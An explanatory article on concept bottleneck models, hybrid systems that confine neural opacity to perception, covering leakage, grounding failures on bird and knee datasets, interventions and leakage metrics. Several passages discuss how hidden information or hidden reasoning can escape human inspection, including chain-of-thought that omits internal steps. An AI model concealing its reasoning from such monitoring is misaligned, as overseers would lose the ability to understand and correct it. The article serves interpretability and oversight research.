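# Hybrid AI systems with opaque perception and inspectable reasoning

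## What it means to confine opacity to perception

Some AI systems have two parts. A neural network turns raw input, such as a camera image, into a short list of named facts, and a second part, which people can read, uses only that list to make a decision. Nobody can fully follow what happens inside the network. The designers accept this for perception, the step from pixels to "there is a person ahead", but keep the step from facts to action readable. Advocates of this design hope that people can find dangerous or mistaken reasoning by reading it and fix it by editing it. Researchers have built such systems to identify birds, grade knee X-rays, play video games and plan a car's path, and some propose the same division for general-purpose AI.

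### Why a trained network is hard to read

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in numbers, starting with those that describe the input, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums to the next layer. A unit that computes one of these sums is called a neuron. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them, example after example, until the outputs come close to the right answers. Engineers choose how the network learns but have much less say over what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of attempts to decode trained networks, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

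A perception network is hard to interpret even with access to its weights. Its neurons can't simply be labeled one by one, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things (polysemanticity) and a single feature often spreads over many neurons (superposition). An appendix to *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) gives the example of a "three-armed spiral galaxy" feature, which may occupy many neurons, in one layer or several. Those neurons also take part in other features.

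### A scene, a list and a rule

Picture a driverless forklift in a warehouse. Its camera delivers an image of a thousand by a thousand colored pixels, which makes three million numbers. A neural network turns them into four entries:

- person ahead: yes
- aisle blocked: no
- floor wet: no
- load raised: yes

A rule then turns the list into an action. The forklift stops if a person is ahead or the aisle is blocked. Otherwise, it slows down if the floor is wet or the load is raised, and drives at normal speed if neither is true. With this list, the forklift stops.

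The network is the *perceiver*, the opaque, learned part that turns raw input into named facts. The rule is the *reasoner*, which decides from those facts. A reasoner could also be a short weighted sum, a decision tree, a logic program or a planner. Each fact the perceiver passes to the reasoner is a *concept*, a named property that people understand. A concept can be hard (yes or no) or soft (a continuous score such as 0.8).

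If the forklift stops for no good reason, this division lets a technician trace the fault by looking at the list. A false entry points to a fault in the perceiver, while a wrong action from a correct list points to one in the rule. If the "person" is really a coat on a hook, the technician can change the first entry to "no" and run the rule again, and the forklift slows down instead of stopping. Researchers call such a correction an *intervention*. An inspector can also check the rule completely, because four yes-or-no entries allow only sixteen lists. Thirty entries would allow more than a billion, so the inspector would have to understand the rule instead of checking every list.

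*Grounding* is the link between a concept's name and what in the input makes the perceiver report it. If every person in the training images wore an orange vest, the network may report "person ahead" in response to the vest and then miss a visitor in a gray coat. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of model, distinguishes grounding from the choice of concepts and their intended meanings, which earlier work tended to conflate. A team can choose excellent concepts and still ground them badly. *Completeness* is how fully the true concept values determine the right answer. The forklift's list has no entry for an open trench in the floor, so the rule cannot take into account a trench that does not count as a blocked aisle, however good the perceiver is.

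### Where the design comes from

Readable reasoning is the older half of these hybrid systems. From the mid-1950s until the 1990s, most AI research was symbolic, meaning that programs manipulated statements people could read. Its commercial success was the expert system, a program that applied if-then rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, developed in the 1970s, used about 450 rules to diagnose blood infections. Its facts came from laboratory results and doctors' observations, so people did most of the perception. Collecting rules by hand was slow, the programs failed on cases outside their narrow field, and logic provided no general way to derive facts from pixels.

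Learned perception gradually filled that gap. Around 2009, Lampert and colleagues and, separately, Kumar and colleagues built image recognition systems that first detected attributes chosen by people and then used them to identify what was in the picture. Such a system could recognize a kind of animal absent from its training photographs if someone supplied a description. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) cites both as early forms of the *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts a set of concepts and bases its final prediction only on them. A smaller community had worked since the 1990s on *neuro-symbolic systems*, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. This work revived in the mid-2010s as deep networks became good at processing images.

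Koh and colleagues gave the concept bottleneck model its current name and form in 2020. Of the more than 100 papers that Knab and colleagues review, 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Over 80% deal only with images, and nearly all study models that label single inputs. The literature therefore covers image classification much more thoroughly than systems like the forklift, which must act repeatedly in an environment that its own actions change.

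### The formal statement

Let x be the raw input, c the true values of the concepts, and y the right answer. A hat marks a value the system computes. The perceiver is a function g that estimates the concept values from the input, ĉ = g(x). The reasoner is a function f that produces the system's answer from those estimates, ŷ = f(ĉ).

Since f receives only ĉ, the answer ŷ can depend on the image only through the reported concepts. Any builder can ensure this by leaving out other connections between the image and the answer. It guarantees little by itself, because it doesn't limit what information the numbers in ĉ carry.

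The assumption that Knab and colleagues identify behind the design is stronger:

y ⊥ x | c

The symbols mean that y is independent of x once c is known. Somebody who already has the true value of every concept would learn nothing more about the right answer by looking at the image. For the forklift, any two scenes with the same four true entries must call for the same action. Two dry, clear aisles that differ only in that one has a trench break this condition, because their entries match but the right actions differ. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses the same requirement, completeness, as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in this case with the concepts already given. Completeness depends on the task and the chosen vocabulary, so training cannot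 make it true of a list that lacks a needed entry. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incomplete lists as the normal case outside the laboratory, since annotation is expensive and nobody can name every relevant concept in advance.

The value a perceiver reports for a concept should also carry no information about the image beyond the concept itself. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this requirement as I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0, where Z_j is the value the network computes for concept j, X is the image and C_j is the true value of the concept. Among images in which the floor really is wet, for example, the value for "floor wet" should not vary with the time of day, the aisle number or the presence of a person. Ordinary training does not enforce this, because it rewards a value from which the true concept can be recovered,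 and such a value could also encode the entire image. Taken literally, the requirement is so strict that a perceiver violates it even if it overlooks puddles only in dim light.

Surplus information matters most for safety when it bears on the answer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines *leakage* as the concept layer passing on information about the target that the concept labels do not contain. Hard concepts leave less room for leakage. Four yes-or-no entries can carry at most four bits, whereas a single soft score stored in 32 bits can carry up to 32.

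An incomplete list of concepts also makes leakage more likely. When the right answer depends on something that no concept names, training that rewards right answers pushes the missing information into any concept values that can carry it. Knab and colleagues note that the risk is greatest when the perceiver and reasoner are trained together, because training can then produce a code between them that no person chose.

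### Explanations added afterward, and reasoning written out

Most work on explaining neural networks examines a network after training, without changing it. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Barez and colleagues point out that such a map can show which regions influenced the output but not how the network used them. If a forklift ran on one opaque network, a bright patch over a worker would not show whether the network had detected a person, an obstacle or an orange surface.

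Another tool, the probe, is a small classifier trained to recover a concept from the activity inside a trained network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that a probe can recover a concept perfectly even when the network doesn't use that information. They attribute this to the network's training, which rewarded correct predictions but not valid explanations. They work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, so they have a stake in this argument, but Barez and colleagues also hold that probes generally provide no causal evidence about a concept's role.

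Madsen and colleagues also draw a distinction that is useful for the two-part design. An explanation is *causally faithful* if the decision depends on the stated values in the stated way, and *semantically faithful* if those values mean what their labels say. A concept layer followed by a simple sum is causally faithful by construction, because changing an entry changes the answer in exact proportion to its weight, but it may not be semantically faithful. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" also encodes gender, so a reader who trusts the label misunderstands the decision even though every calculation of the variable's effect is correct.

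Large language models seem to offer an easier way to inspect reasoning, because a user can ask for it in writing. This text, known as a chain of thought, comes between the question and the answer, much as the forklift's list comes between image and action. But the same network produces both the text and the answer, and it can reach the answer through internal steps that the text leaves out. The forklift's rule cannot bypass the list in this way. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, which relies on written reasoning to monitor its models, expect that reasoning to become less informative as models grow more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

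### The safety argument and its five conditions

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case for confining opacity to perception runs as follows.

1. The perceiver only recognizes what is in the input. All weighing, planning and choosing happens in the reasoner.
2. The reasoner receives the named facts and no other information.
3. Each fact means what its name says.
4. People can read the reasoner and follow it from facts to action.
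5. Therefore people can find dangerous or mistaken reasoning by inspection, and can correct it by changing a rule or a fact.

The steps hang together, so the dispute is over whether real systems satisfy the premises. There is a practical requirement as well, since a safe design protects nobody if its poor performance keeps people from using it. That gives five conditions, each with its own way of failing:

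- No leakage: otherwise the system acts on information that no entry names, and a person who reads the list gets the wrong reasons for the action.
- Correct grounding: otherwise a sound rule operates on words that mean something else, possibly while giving right answers throughout training, a failure known as a *reasoning shortcut*.
- A reasoner people can really read: otherwise, say with thousands of weighted terms, inspection is possible in principle and useless in practice.
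- Enough accuracy: otherwise builders return to an opaque network or add a *side channel*, a deliberate path that carries unnamed information past the concepts.
- A perceiver that does no hidden reasoning: otherwise the dangerous step takes place before anything readable begins.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. On this view, when the list is incomplete, a strict ban on leakage lowers accuracy and can make interventions less useful, while a suitably trained model can leak and still respond well to correction. This is a serious argument for someone like a radiologist who wants a helpful tool, but it does not establish the second premise, because a model may respond well to every correction and still sometimes act for a reason that appears nowhere in its list. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the safety concerns about leakage legitimate, treats them as a general problem of neural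 networks and does not try to rebut them.

The condition on hidden reasoning is harder to test. Espinosa Zarlenga lists three standard measures for concept-based models: whether the final answers are right, whether the reported concepts are right, and whether the answers improve when people supply correct concept values. Suppose the forklift had a single concept, "safe to proceed", and the rule "go if safe to proceed, otherwise stop". A good enough network could do well on all three measures without leaking, and with an accurate label and an easily understood rule, even though it would make the whole judgment internally.

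The boundary of perception depends on which concepts the builders choose. "Floor wet" is within it, but "person about to step out" includes a prediction of what someone will do. The boundary is even less clear when the system acts over time, because it then needs a memory of what happened a minute ago. If the network stores that memory in its own opaque format, it could also store a plan there.

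## Bird species and knee X-rays: the first concept bottleneck models

A radiologist using an ordinary neural network can't ask whether it would still predict severe arthritis if the X-ray showed no bone spur, because nothing inside the network represents "bone spur" in a form that a person could edit. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used this example to motivate the design that most later work builds on. The attribute-based systems of 2009 had fallen behind ordinary networks in accuracy, which left the impression that readable concepts make a model less accurate. Koh and colleagues rebuilt the idea with modern networks and tried it on two tasks, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying bird species.

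### Two tasks and the source of their labels

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a project that collected data on people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 images of single knees from 4,172 patients. The task was to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which ran from 0 to 3 after the researchers merged its two lowest levels. The ten concepts were signs that radiologists use to assign the grade: narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and bone spurs and hardened bone at four places each. Radiologists had scored these signs separately for each knee, so two knees with the same grade could have different scores. But nobody had scored spurs or hardened bone for people whose knees had never reached the threshold for arthritis, and the researchers entered zeros for those signs.

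The bird task used CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A single online worker, not a bird expert, marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color or beak shape. The marks are noisy, since one worker may call a belly red and another call it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the mark "black wings", every crow photograph received it. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had, which left 112. As a result, all photographs of a species share the same list, even when the bird's wings or legs are out of sight, and this explains much of what later researchers found.

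It also affected many papers. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird collection and 6 used the knee X-rays.

### Two losses and three ways of training

A concept bottleneck model can be made from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have exactly one neuron per concept and adding a training goal that pushes each of those neurons to match its concept. Everything before that layer becomes the perceiver g, and everything after it becomes the reasoner f. For the birds, f was a single weighted sum per species, but even this simple reasoner had 22,400 weights (112 attributes times 200 species). For the knees, f was a three-layer neural network, so a radiologist could read and edit its inputs but could not read the network itself like a rule.

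Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. There are two here. The concept loss L_C compares the reported concepts with the labeled ones, and the task loss L_Y compares the final answer with the right one. With x, c and y as before, Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training: g minimizes L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimizes L_Y(f(c), y), using the labeled concepts as its input.
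- Sequential training: g learns in the same way and then stays fixed, and f minimizes L_Y(f(g(x)), y), using the concepts that g reports.
- Joint training: g and f together minimize L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c), where the number λ sets how much the concepts count.

Independent training fits the reasoner to true concept values, which are also what a person supplies when correcting the list. In normal use, however, the reasoner receives the perceiver's imperfect reports, which were not in its training data. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training the reasoner on those reports, while the perceiver is still trained only to report concepts. If the perceiver often confuses two beak shapes, the reasoner can learn to give beak shape less weight.

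Joint training creates such an incentive because the task loss also trains the perceiver and can shift the concept values toward whatever helps the final answer. As λ approaches zero, the system becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows, it approaches sequential training. The researchers chose the λ that gave the best final answers while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for the knee X-rays and 0.01 for the bird species.

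### Accuracy against an ordinary network

The table gives the share of wrong answers for the birds and the root mean square error for the knees, which is roughly the size of a typical error in grade points.

| Training | Knee grade, error | Bird species, wrong | Bird attributes, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
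| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

On the knee X-rays, adding the concept layer did not reduce accuracy, and two of the three versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues call the results on both tasks comparable to those of ordinary networks. For the birds, that overstates how well two of the three versions did, since the independent model made over a third more mistakes than the ordinary network. The jointly trained model, which could reshape the concepts during training, closed most of the gap.

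Training a model on named concepts gave a more accurate readout than searching for them afterward. The concept bottleneck model got about 97% of bird attributes right, while probes trained to recover the attributes from an ordinary network got about 91% right.

Another experiment suggested that the concepts also made the models more robust to changes in background. The researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of scenery, so that the background predicted the species during training. They then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified between 48% and 50%. A plausible reason is that many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the scenery was less useful to the perceiver for predicting it.

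### Correcting a concept by hand

The main attraction of the design was that it allowed interventions. A made-up knee model with three concepts, each scored from 0 to 3, shows the steps. Its reasoner is a weighted sum:

grade = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.3 × bone spurs + 0.2 × hardened bone

1. The perceiver reports narrowing 1, bone spurs 3 and hardened bone 1.
2. The reasoner computes 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.6, which rounds to grade 2.
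3. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes that entry from 3 to 0.
4. The reasoner computes 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7, which rounds to grade 1.

Nobody retrains anything, and the perceiver plays no part in the last step.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted concept values with the labeled ones. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but did best once all ten concepts were corrected. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) repeated the knee experiment in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and measured an error of 0.16 when the reasoner received all ten true values, compared with 0.44 when it relied on the perceiver. Most of the error on knees thus came from perception,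 as intended in this design.

Corrections also helped on the bird task, though it took several to produce a large gain. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic. The results assume an expert who never errs, and the "true" values came from the species lists, so every correction also gave the model noise-free information about the species.

Joint training can undermine this. Suppose the made-up perceiver consistently reports bone spurs one point too high, and the reasoner, trained along with it, has learned to subtract 0.3 from every grade to compensate. For a knee whose three true scores are all 1, the perceiver reports 1, 2 and 1, and the reasoner computes 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.0, which is right. If a radiologist then correctly changes the 2 to a 1, the answer drops to 0.7. The accurate correction makes the result worse because joint training has given the "bone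 spurs" score a different meaning from the one the radiologist uses.

Koh and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a joint knee model with λ at 0.01, so that the concepts hardly counted. Replacing the model's predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Margeloiu and colleagues found a related symptom at the normal setting of λ = 1, in knee models trained with only one concept each. A predictor given the true value of that one sign had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the sign, while the joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. The joint models could only do this well if their single number carried information about the knee beyond the sign it was named after, which is leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only version that achieves what the design is meant to.

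Correcting the sequential and joint bird models was also difficult because they passed on raw scores, which had no fixed value for "yes" or "no". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". A joint model that passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to correction, but its species error rate was 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

When Koh and colleagues replaced the small network in the knee models with a weighted sum, accuracy before correction hardly changed, but corrections helped less. This remains a problem for anyone who wants a readable reasoner, and the researchers could not explain it.

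### Evidence from the wrong part of the bird

Koh and colleagues took high concept accuracy as a sign that the concepts matched their names, though a footnote warned that a skewed test set could hide reliance on spurious cues. Whether a concept matches its name is a question about grounding. For images, part of that question is spatial, such as whether the evidence for "tail color" comes from the tail.

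Margeloiu and colleagues first checked which pixels individual concepts relied on, using saliency maps. For "wing pattern" the map covered the entire bird, and for "leg color" it missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so independent training, the remedy for leakage, did not fix it. The evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of a few example images and saliency maps are unreliable. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might be ill-suited to concept layers.

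Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the images instead. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that suffices to determine it, and a model respects locality if only changes inside that region affect the concept's predicted value. In the bird photographs, they blacked out either the part that a concept describes or an unrelated part. If "tail color" depended on the tail, hiding the tail should change its value a lot and hiding the head very little. In a standard concept bottleneck model, hiding the described part changed the concept value by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the correct tail color when the tail was blacked out.

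They also show mathematically why a training set can permit this. Say that several other attributes each act as a hint about tail color. Each hint is wrong at most a fraction α of the time, each is available in at least a fraction β of the images, and there are s of them. For hints that occur independently, a predictor that never uses the tail can keep its error to

ε ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

With ten hints, each available in 30% of images and wrong 2% of the time, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5%. The more strongly the attributes are correlated, the less we can infer from high concept accuracy about where the evidence came from.

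The same paper also tested artificial images of triangles and squares, in which the shape at one position gives no hint about the shape at another. Blacking out the relevant object changed the concept value by 0.5, while blacking out another object changed it by only 0.05, so the network used the right region when nothing else was informative. Deliberately engineered changes elsewhere in the image could still flip its concept predictions, but neural networks in general are vulnerable to such attacks. On the real photographs, concept values became steadier as the training images covered more combinations of attributes. Both results suggest that the data cause much of the problem.

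### Attributes swapped into synthetic birds

Ordinary test photographs can't show whether a model detects a blue crown or recognizes a Blue Jay and reports everything Blue Jays have, but a picture of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown can. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 38,400 such pictures, covering 33 species and 768 pairings of a species with an attribute it doesn't normally have. Like the models under test, the generator tied attributes to species, and it tended to draw a normal Blue Jay whatever the prompt. The researchers therefore generated two images together, one of the Blue Jay and one of another bird with a yellow crown, and used the second to guide the first. An automatic filter and human checkers then removed the failures. People who labeled the finished pictures identified the new attribute 94% of the time.

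The test measures the share of pictures in which the model reports the attribute that was swapped in (S⁺) and the share in which it does not report the one that was removed (S⁻). The independently trained model of Koh and colleagues scored 40.8% on S⁺ and 51.6% on S⁻, and the jointly trained one scored 34.3% and 54.0%. On real photographs, both models were about 96% accurate on the same attributes.

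The two numbers have to be read together because a model that outputs "no" for every attribute gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second. One model in the test came very close to that. The independent model did badly on both measures, marking the absent old attribute as present in 48% of the pictures and the visible new one in only 41%. For the Blue Jay with the yellow crown, Bader and colleagues found that the model's output was exactly the attribute list of the Blue Jay species, including the blue crown. The pictures' artificial look may explain some of the drop, but that alone would not explain why the errors follow the species list.

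In *CBM-Bench* (November 2026), Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues ran this test on six kinds of concept bottleneck model, including several designed to repair faults of the original. The models did well on the usual measures. They named the right species in 70% to 74% of photographs, against 73% for an ordinary network of the same type, and five of the six got 95% or 96% of the attributes right. The sixth, which Almudévar and colleagues designed to strip surplus information from each concept, got 72%. On the synthetic birds, the scores of all six fell to between 28% and 34% for reporting the new attribute and between 50% and 61% for leaving out the old one, so six years of new designs had not solved the problem.

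Alshami and colleagues also measured where the evidence lies, with a score called the Energy Pointing Game. An attribution method, which is a more refined relative of the saliency map, assigns each pixel a share of the credit for a concept. The score is the fraction of the positive credit that falls inside the region where the concept belongs:

EPG = (positive credit inside the region) / (positive credit in the whole image)

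If 30% of the credit for "wing color" falls on the wing, the score is 0.3. With Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, the six models scored between 0.26 and 0.40 on the birds, so most of the credit lay outside the right part. However, the scores varied with the method. A second method gave 0.22 to 0.29 and a third gave 0.53 to 0.68, and the three methods' rankings of the models barely matched. A wing also fills only a fraction of a photograph, so 0.3 may still be higher than the score from spreading credit evenly over the image. The swapped attributes are stronger evidence because they don't depend on an attribution method.

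### Memorized species lists

The suspected cause is the majority vote. It gives every photograph of a species the same 112 entries, so a perceiver can get all of them right by recognizing the species and outputting its list, without detecting any of the attributes. Neither the concept loss nor concept accuracy on new photographs of the same species distinguishes this shortcut from real attribute detection.

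Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species-level entries match the original annotations for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A perception model that faithfully reported what each annotator saw would therefore score about 82% on the standard test, well below the usual 95% or more. Very high concept accuracy on this dataset is itself a sign that a model is reproducing the species list rather than describing the photograph.

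They then tested how well three kinds of predictor could name the species from the attributes people had marked for each photograph. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, far below the 70% or more reported for concept bottleneck models. The marks are noisy and omit gradations that a network can detect, so Saralajew and colleagues treat this figure as a reference point, not a ceiling. Still, the gap is so wide that much of the models' success must come from something other than the attributes as people marked them.

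To trace the source of each concept score exactly, the researchers built models in which each score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The share of species that a simple predictor could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. The patches were still often in the wrong place. For concepts describing the head, the strongest patch was near the head in 80% of cases, but for concepts describing the body, it was near the right spot in only 18%. The models were using the head, the most distinctive part of many birds, as a stand-in for the rest. When the researchers trained on concept labels for individual photographs, the figures became 59% for the head and 46% for the body. For tails and legs, they stayed below 10%.

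Better labels therefore help, but they do not fully solve the problem. Bader and colleagues also tested models trained on individual marks. The independent version reported the removed attribute in 26% of the synthetic pictures instead of 48%, but it also detected the new one in only 33% instead of 41%. Within a species the attributes still almost always occur together, so models can still use the shortcut Raman and colleagues describe.

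The two groups interpret the same result in opposite ways. Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, partly because irrelevant changes disturb their concept values less. On the birds, however, hiding the relevant part disturbs those values about as little as hiding an irrelevant one (0.035 against 0.034). Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores don't depend on the evidence, and their own test supports this. Blurring the part that a concept describes changed the species answer in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034, so someone watching the scores would have seen almost no change.

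Recitation also undermines interventions, even with independent training. A person who corrects "curved beak" after inspecting the beak supplies a fact about the beak. If the reasoner learned from the perceiver's scores, as in sequential and joint training, it may treat that entry as evidence about the species as a whole, and then the effect of the correction no longer matches the person's judgment. An independently trained reasoner avoids this problem, but it learned from species lists, in which no Blue Jay has a yellow crown, so its training included none of the odd cases in which a correction would matter most.

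The knee models may be less prone to this problem. Knees with the same grade differ in their signs, so a model cannot learn one fixed list of signs for each grade, except for the zeros entered for people without arthritis. But the tests with hidden parts and swapped attributes used birds, everyday objects and simple shapes, and it is still unknown whether a knee model's "bone spurs" prediction depends on the bone spurs in the X-ray.

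## Animals identified from part labels: information that leaks through the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga notes that a bird's true attribute list is enough to determine its class. The concepts in PartImageNet, a collection of 24,067 photographs of animals and objects, give much less information. It has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all names of parts, such as "quadruped head", "snake body", "fish fin" and "car side mirror". In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues used it to see what concept bottleneck models do when the concepts are not enough to determine the class.

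The part names fall into eleven groups, such as quadrupeds, birds, snakes and cars. Snakes have only two part names, "snake head" and "snake body", so a correct list of parts can show that a photograph contains a snake but not which kind. If all 158 classes were equally common, someone who always knew the group and guessed within it would be right about 7% of the time (11 out of 158). Knowing which parts are visible helps a little more. A predictor that Alshami and colleagues trained on the true part labels was right about 12% of the time.

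The table compares this with the six concept bottleneck models tested and with an ordinary network. It also includes results for Pascal-Part, a smaller dataset with 20 classes and 89 part names.

| Input to the reasoner | PartImageNet, classes right | Pascal-Part, classes right |
|---|---|---|
| True part labels | about 12% | – |
| Hard concepts (three models) | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Soft concepts (three models) | 71–75% | 80–83% |
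| No concepts (ordinary network) | 77% | 89% |

The hard-concept models pass on only yes or no for each part. On PartImageNet, they worked as designed but did badly, scoring within three points of the predictor that used the true labels. The soft-concept models got about six times as many photographs right as that predictor.

This surplus of about 60 points must come from information about the animal that the scores carry and no part name covers, because a perfect report of every named part would not contain it. Sharper perception can't explain the surplus. A perceiver might notice a snake's head that the annotators had overlooked, but "snake head" and "snake body" would still not distinguish two kinds of snake.

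Concept accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was 98% or 99% for all six models. Those scores are also less impressive than they sound, because an average training photograph shows only about three of the 40 parts, according to the part counts. A perceiver that reported "no" for every part would be right about 92% of the time.

Pascal-Part is weaker evidence because part names such as "beak", "handlebar" and "saddle" narrow down the 20 possible classes much further, and because there is no figure for a predictor given the true labels. Two variants of the same hard-concept design scored 52% and 70% on this dataset with equal concept accuracy. Some of the gap between hard and soft models may therefore come from the difficulty of training hard models, which had only 2,358 photographs to train on here.

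### How one score can identify four species

A small example shows how a score can do two jobs at once. Suppose there are four equally common species, A to D, and a single concept, "striped", which is true of A and B. Joint training has produced a perceiver with these outputs:

| Species | Truly striped | Soft score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | yes |
| B | yes | 0.85 | yes |
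| C | no | 0.15 | no |
| D | no | 0.05 | no |

Concept accuracy is 100% because every score is on the correct side of 0.5. But each species also has its own score for stripes, so the score identifies the animal as well as indicating whether it has stripes.

Even a simple reasoner can decode this. With s as the score, let it compute one weighted sum per species and choose the largest:

- A: 3s − 1.5
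- B: 2s − 0.6
- C: s − 0.1
- D: 0

For s = 0.85, the sums are 1.05, 1.10, 0.75 and 0, so the answer is B. The same rule also identifies the other three species correctly. Although the rule is fully readable, a person who read its weights would get the wrong idea of how it works. They would conclude that stripes are strong evidence for A and slightly weaker evidence for B, and would see nothing suspicious.

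The uncertainty about the species, its entropy H(y), is 2 bits because four species are equally likely. The true concept contains 1 bit of information about the species, while the soft score contains both. Rounding the score to yes or no removes the extra bit. The reasoner can then no longer distinguish A from B or C from D, so task accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

Training would also favor such a code because it can lower the total loss. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Scores of 0.95 and 0.85 for a true "yes" give losses of 0.05 and 0.16, or 0.11 on average, while guessing between two species gives a loss of 0.69. If the reasoner's weights are large enough to make it confident, the code reduces the species loss by about six times as much as it adds to the concept loss. Giving the concept loss more weight doesn't necessarily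 remove the code, because training can shrink the difference between the scores instead. Scores of 0.99 and 0.98 still separate A from B, with an average loss of only 0.015.

### Measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned this comparison into a score. In Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, *concept-task leakage* is the information that a predicted concept holds about the answer, minus the information that the true concept holds, each divided by the entropy of the answer. For concept j:

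CTL_j = max(0, I(ĉ_j; y)/H(y) − I(c_j; y)/H(y))

In the example this is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A negative difference would mean the perceiver had learned the concept poorly, so the formula replaces it with zero. A model's overall score is the average over its concepts.

Concept values can also carry surplus information about each other. *Inter-concept leakage* compares how well two predicted concepts predict one another with how well the true ones do:

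ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

The paper's 2025 preprint gives a medical example. A tumor's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated but are defined separately, and doctors need both. If a model's "grade" score also encodes the stage, a doctor who reads it as grade is misinformed, even if the model's final diagnosis is right.

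Alshami and colleagues add a measure called *purity*, which tests whether each true concept corresponds to exactly one predicted concept. They first compute the variation of information, which is the uncertainty left about the true concept given the predicted one plus the uncertainty left about the predicted concept given the true one. They convert this distance into an agreement score, 1/(1 + distance), then subtract the second-best predictor's agreement from the best one's. In the four-species example, the rounded score has distance 0 and agreement 1. The soft score has distance 1 and agreement 0.5, because knowing that an animal is striped leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether its score is 0.95 or 0.85. Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets. Every model had lower purity on the two part collections, where heads, bodies and feet tend to appear together.

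Parisini and colleagues tested whether leakage scores predict how poorly a model performs after interventions. They replaced all of a model's concept values with the true ones and measured how far its accuracy then fell below that of a reasoner trained on true concepts. Across soft models trained on six versions of artificial datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. The correlation for inter-concept leakage ranged from 0.48 to 0.86, but concept-task leakage was the better predictor on five of the six versions. For an older measure that relies on training extra networks, the correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.82.

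Two models show why such a measure is needed. Both classified computer-drawn 3D shapes and got 100% of the concepts and answers right. When the researchers supplied the true concept values, the first model had no shortfall, but the second fell 67 percentage points short. Their training differed only in the weight given to the concepts, which counted a tenth as much in the second model.

However, a good response to corrections does not rule out leakage. In the four-species example, supplying the true value of "striped" reduces accuracy to 50%, which is the best any reasoner can achieve with that concept alone. The shortfall is therefore zero, even though half of the information the model used was hidden. Parisini and colleagues also conclude that, in general, a bad response proves leakage but a good one leaves the question open.

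Their experiments also identified conditions that increase leakage:

- Counting the concepts less in training increased it. Counting them more reduced it, but only to a minimum above zero.
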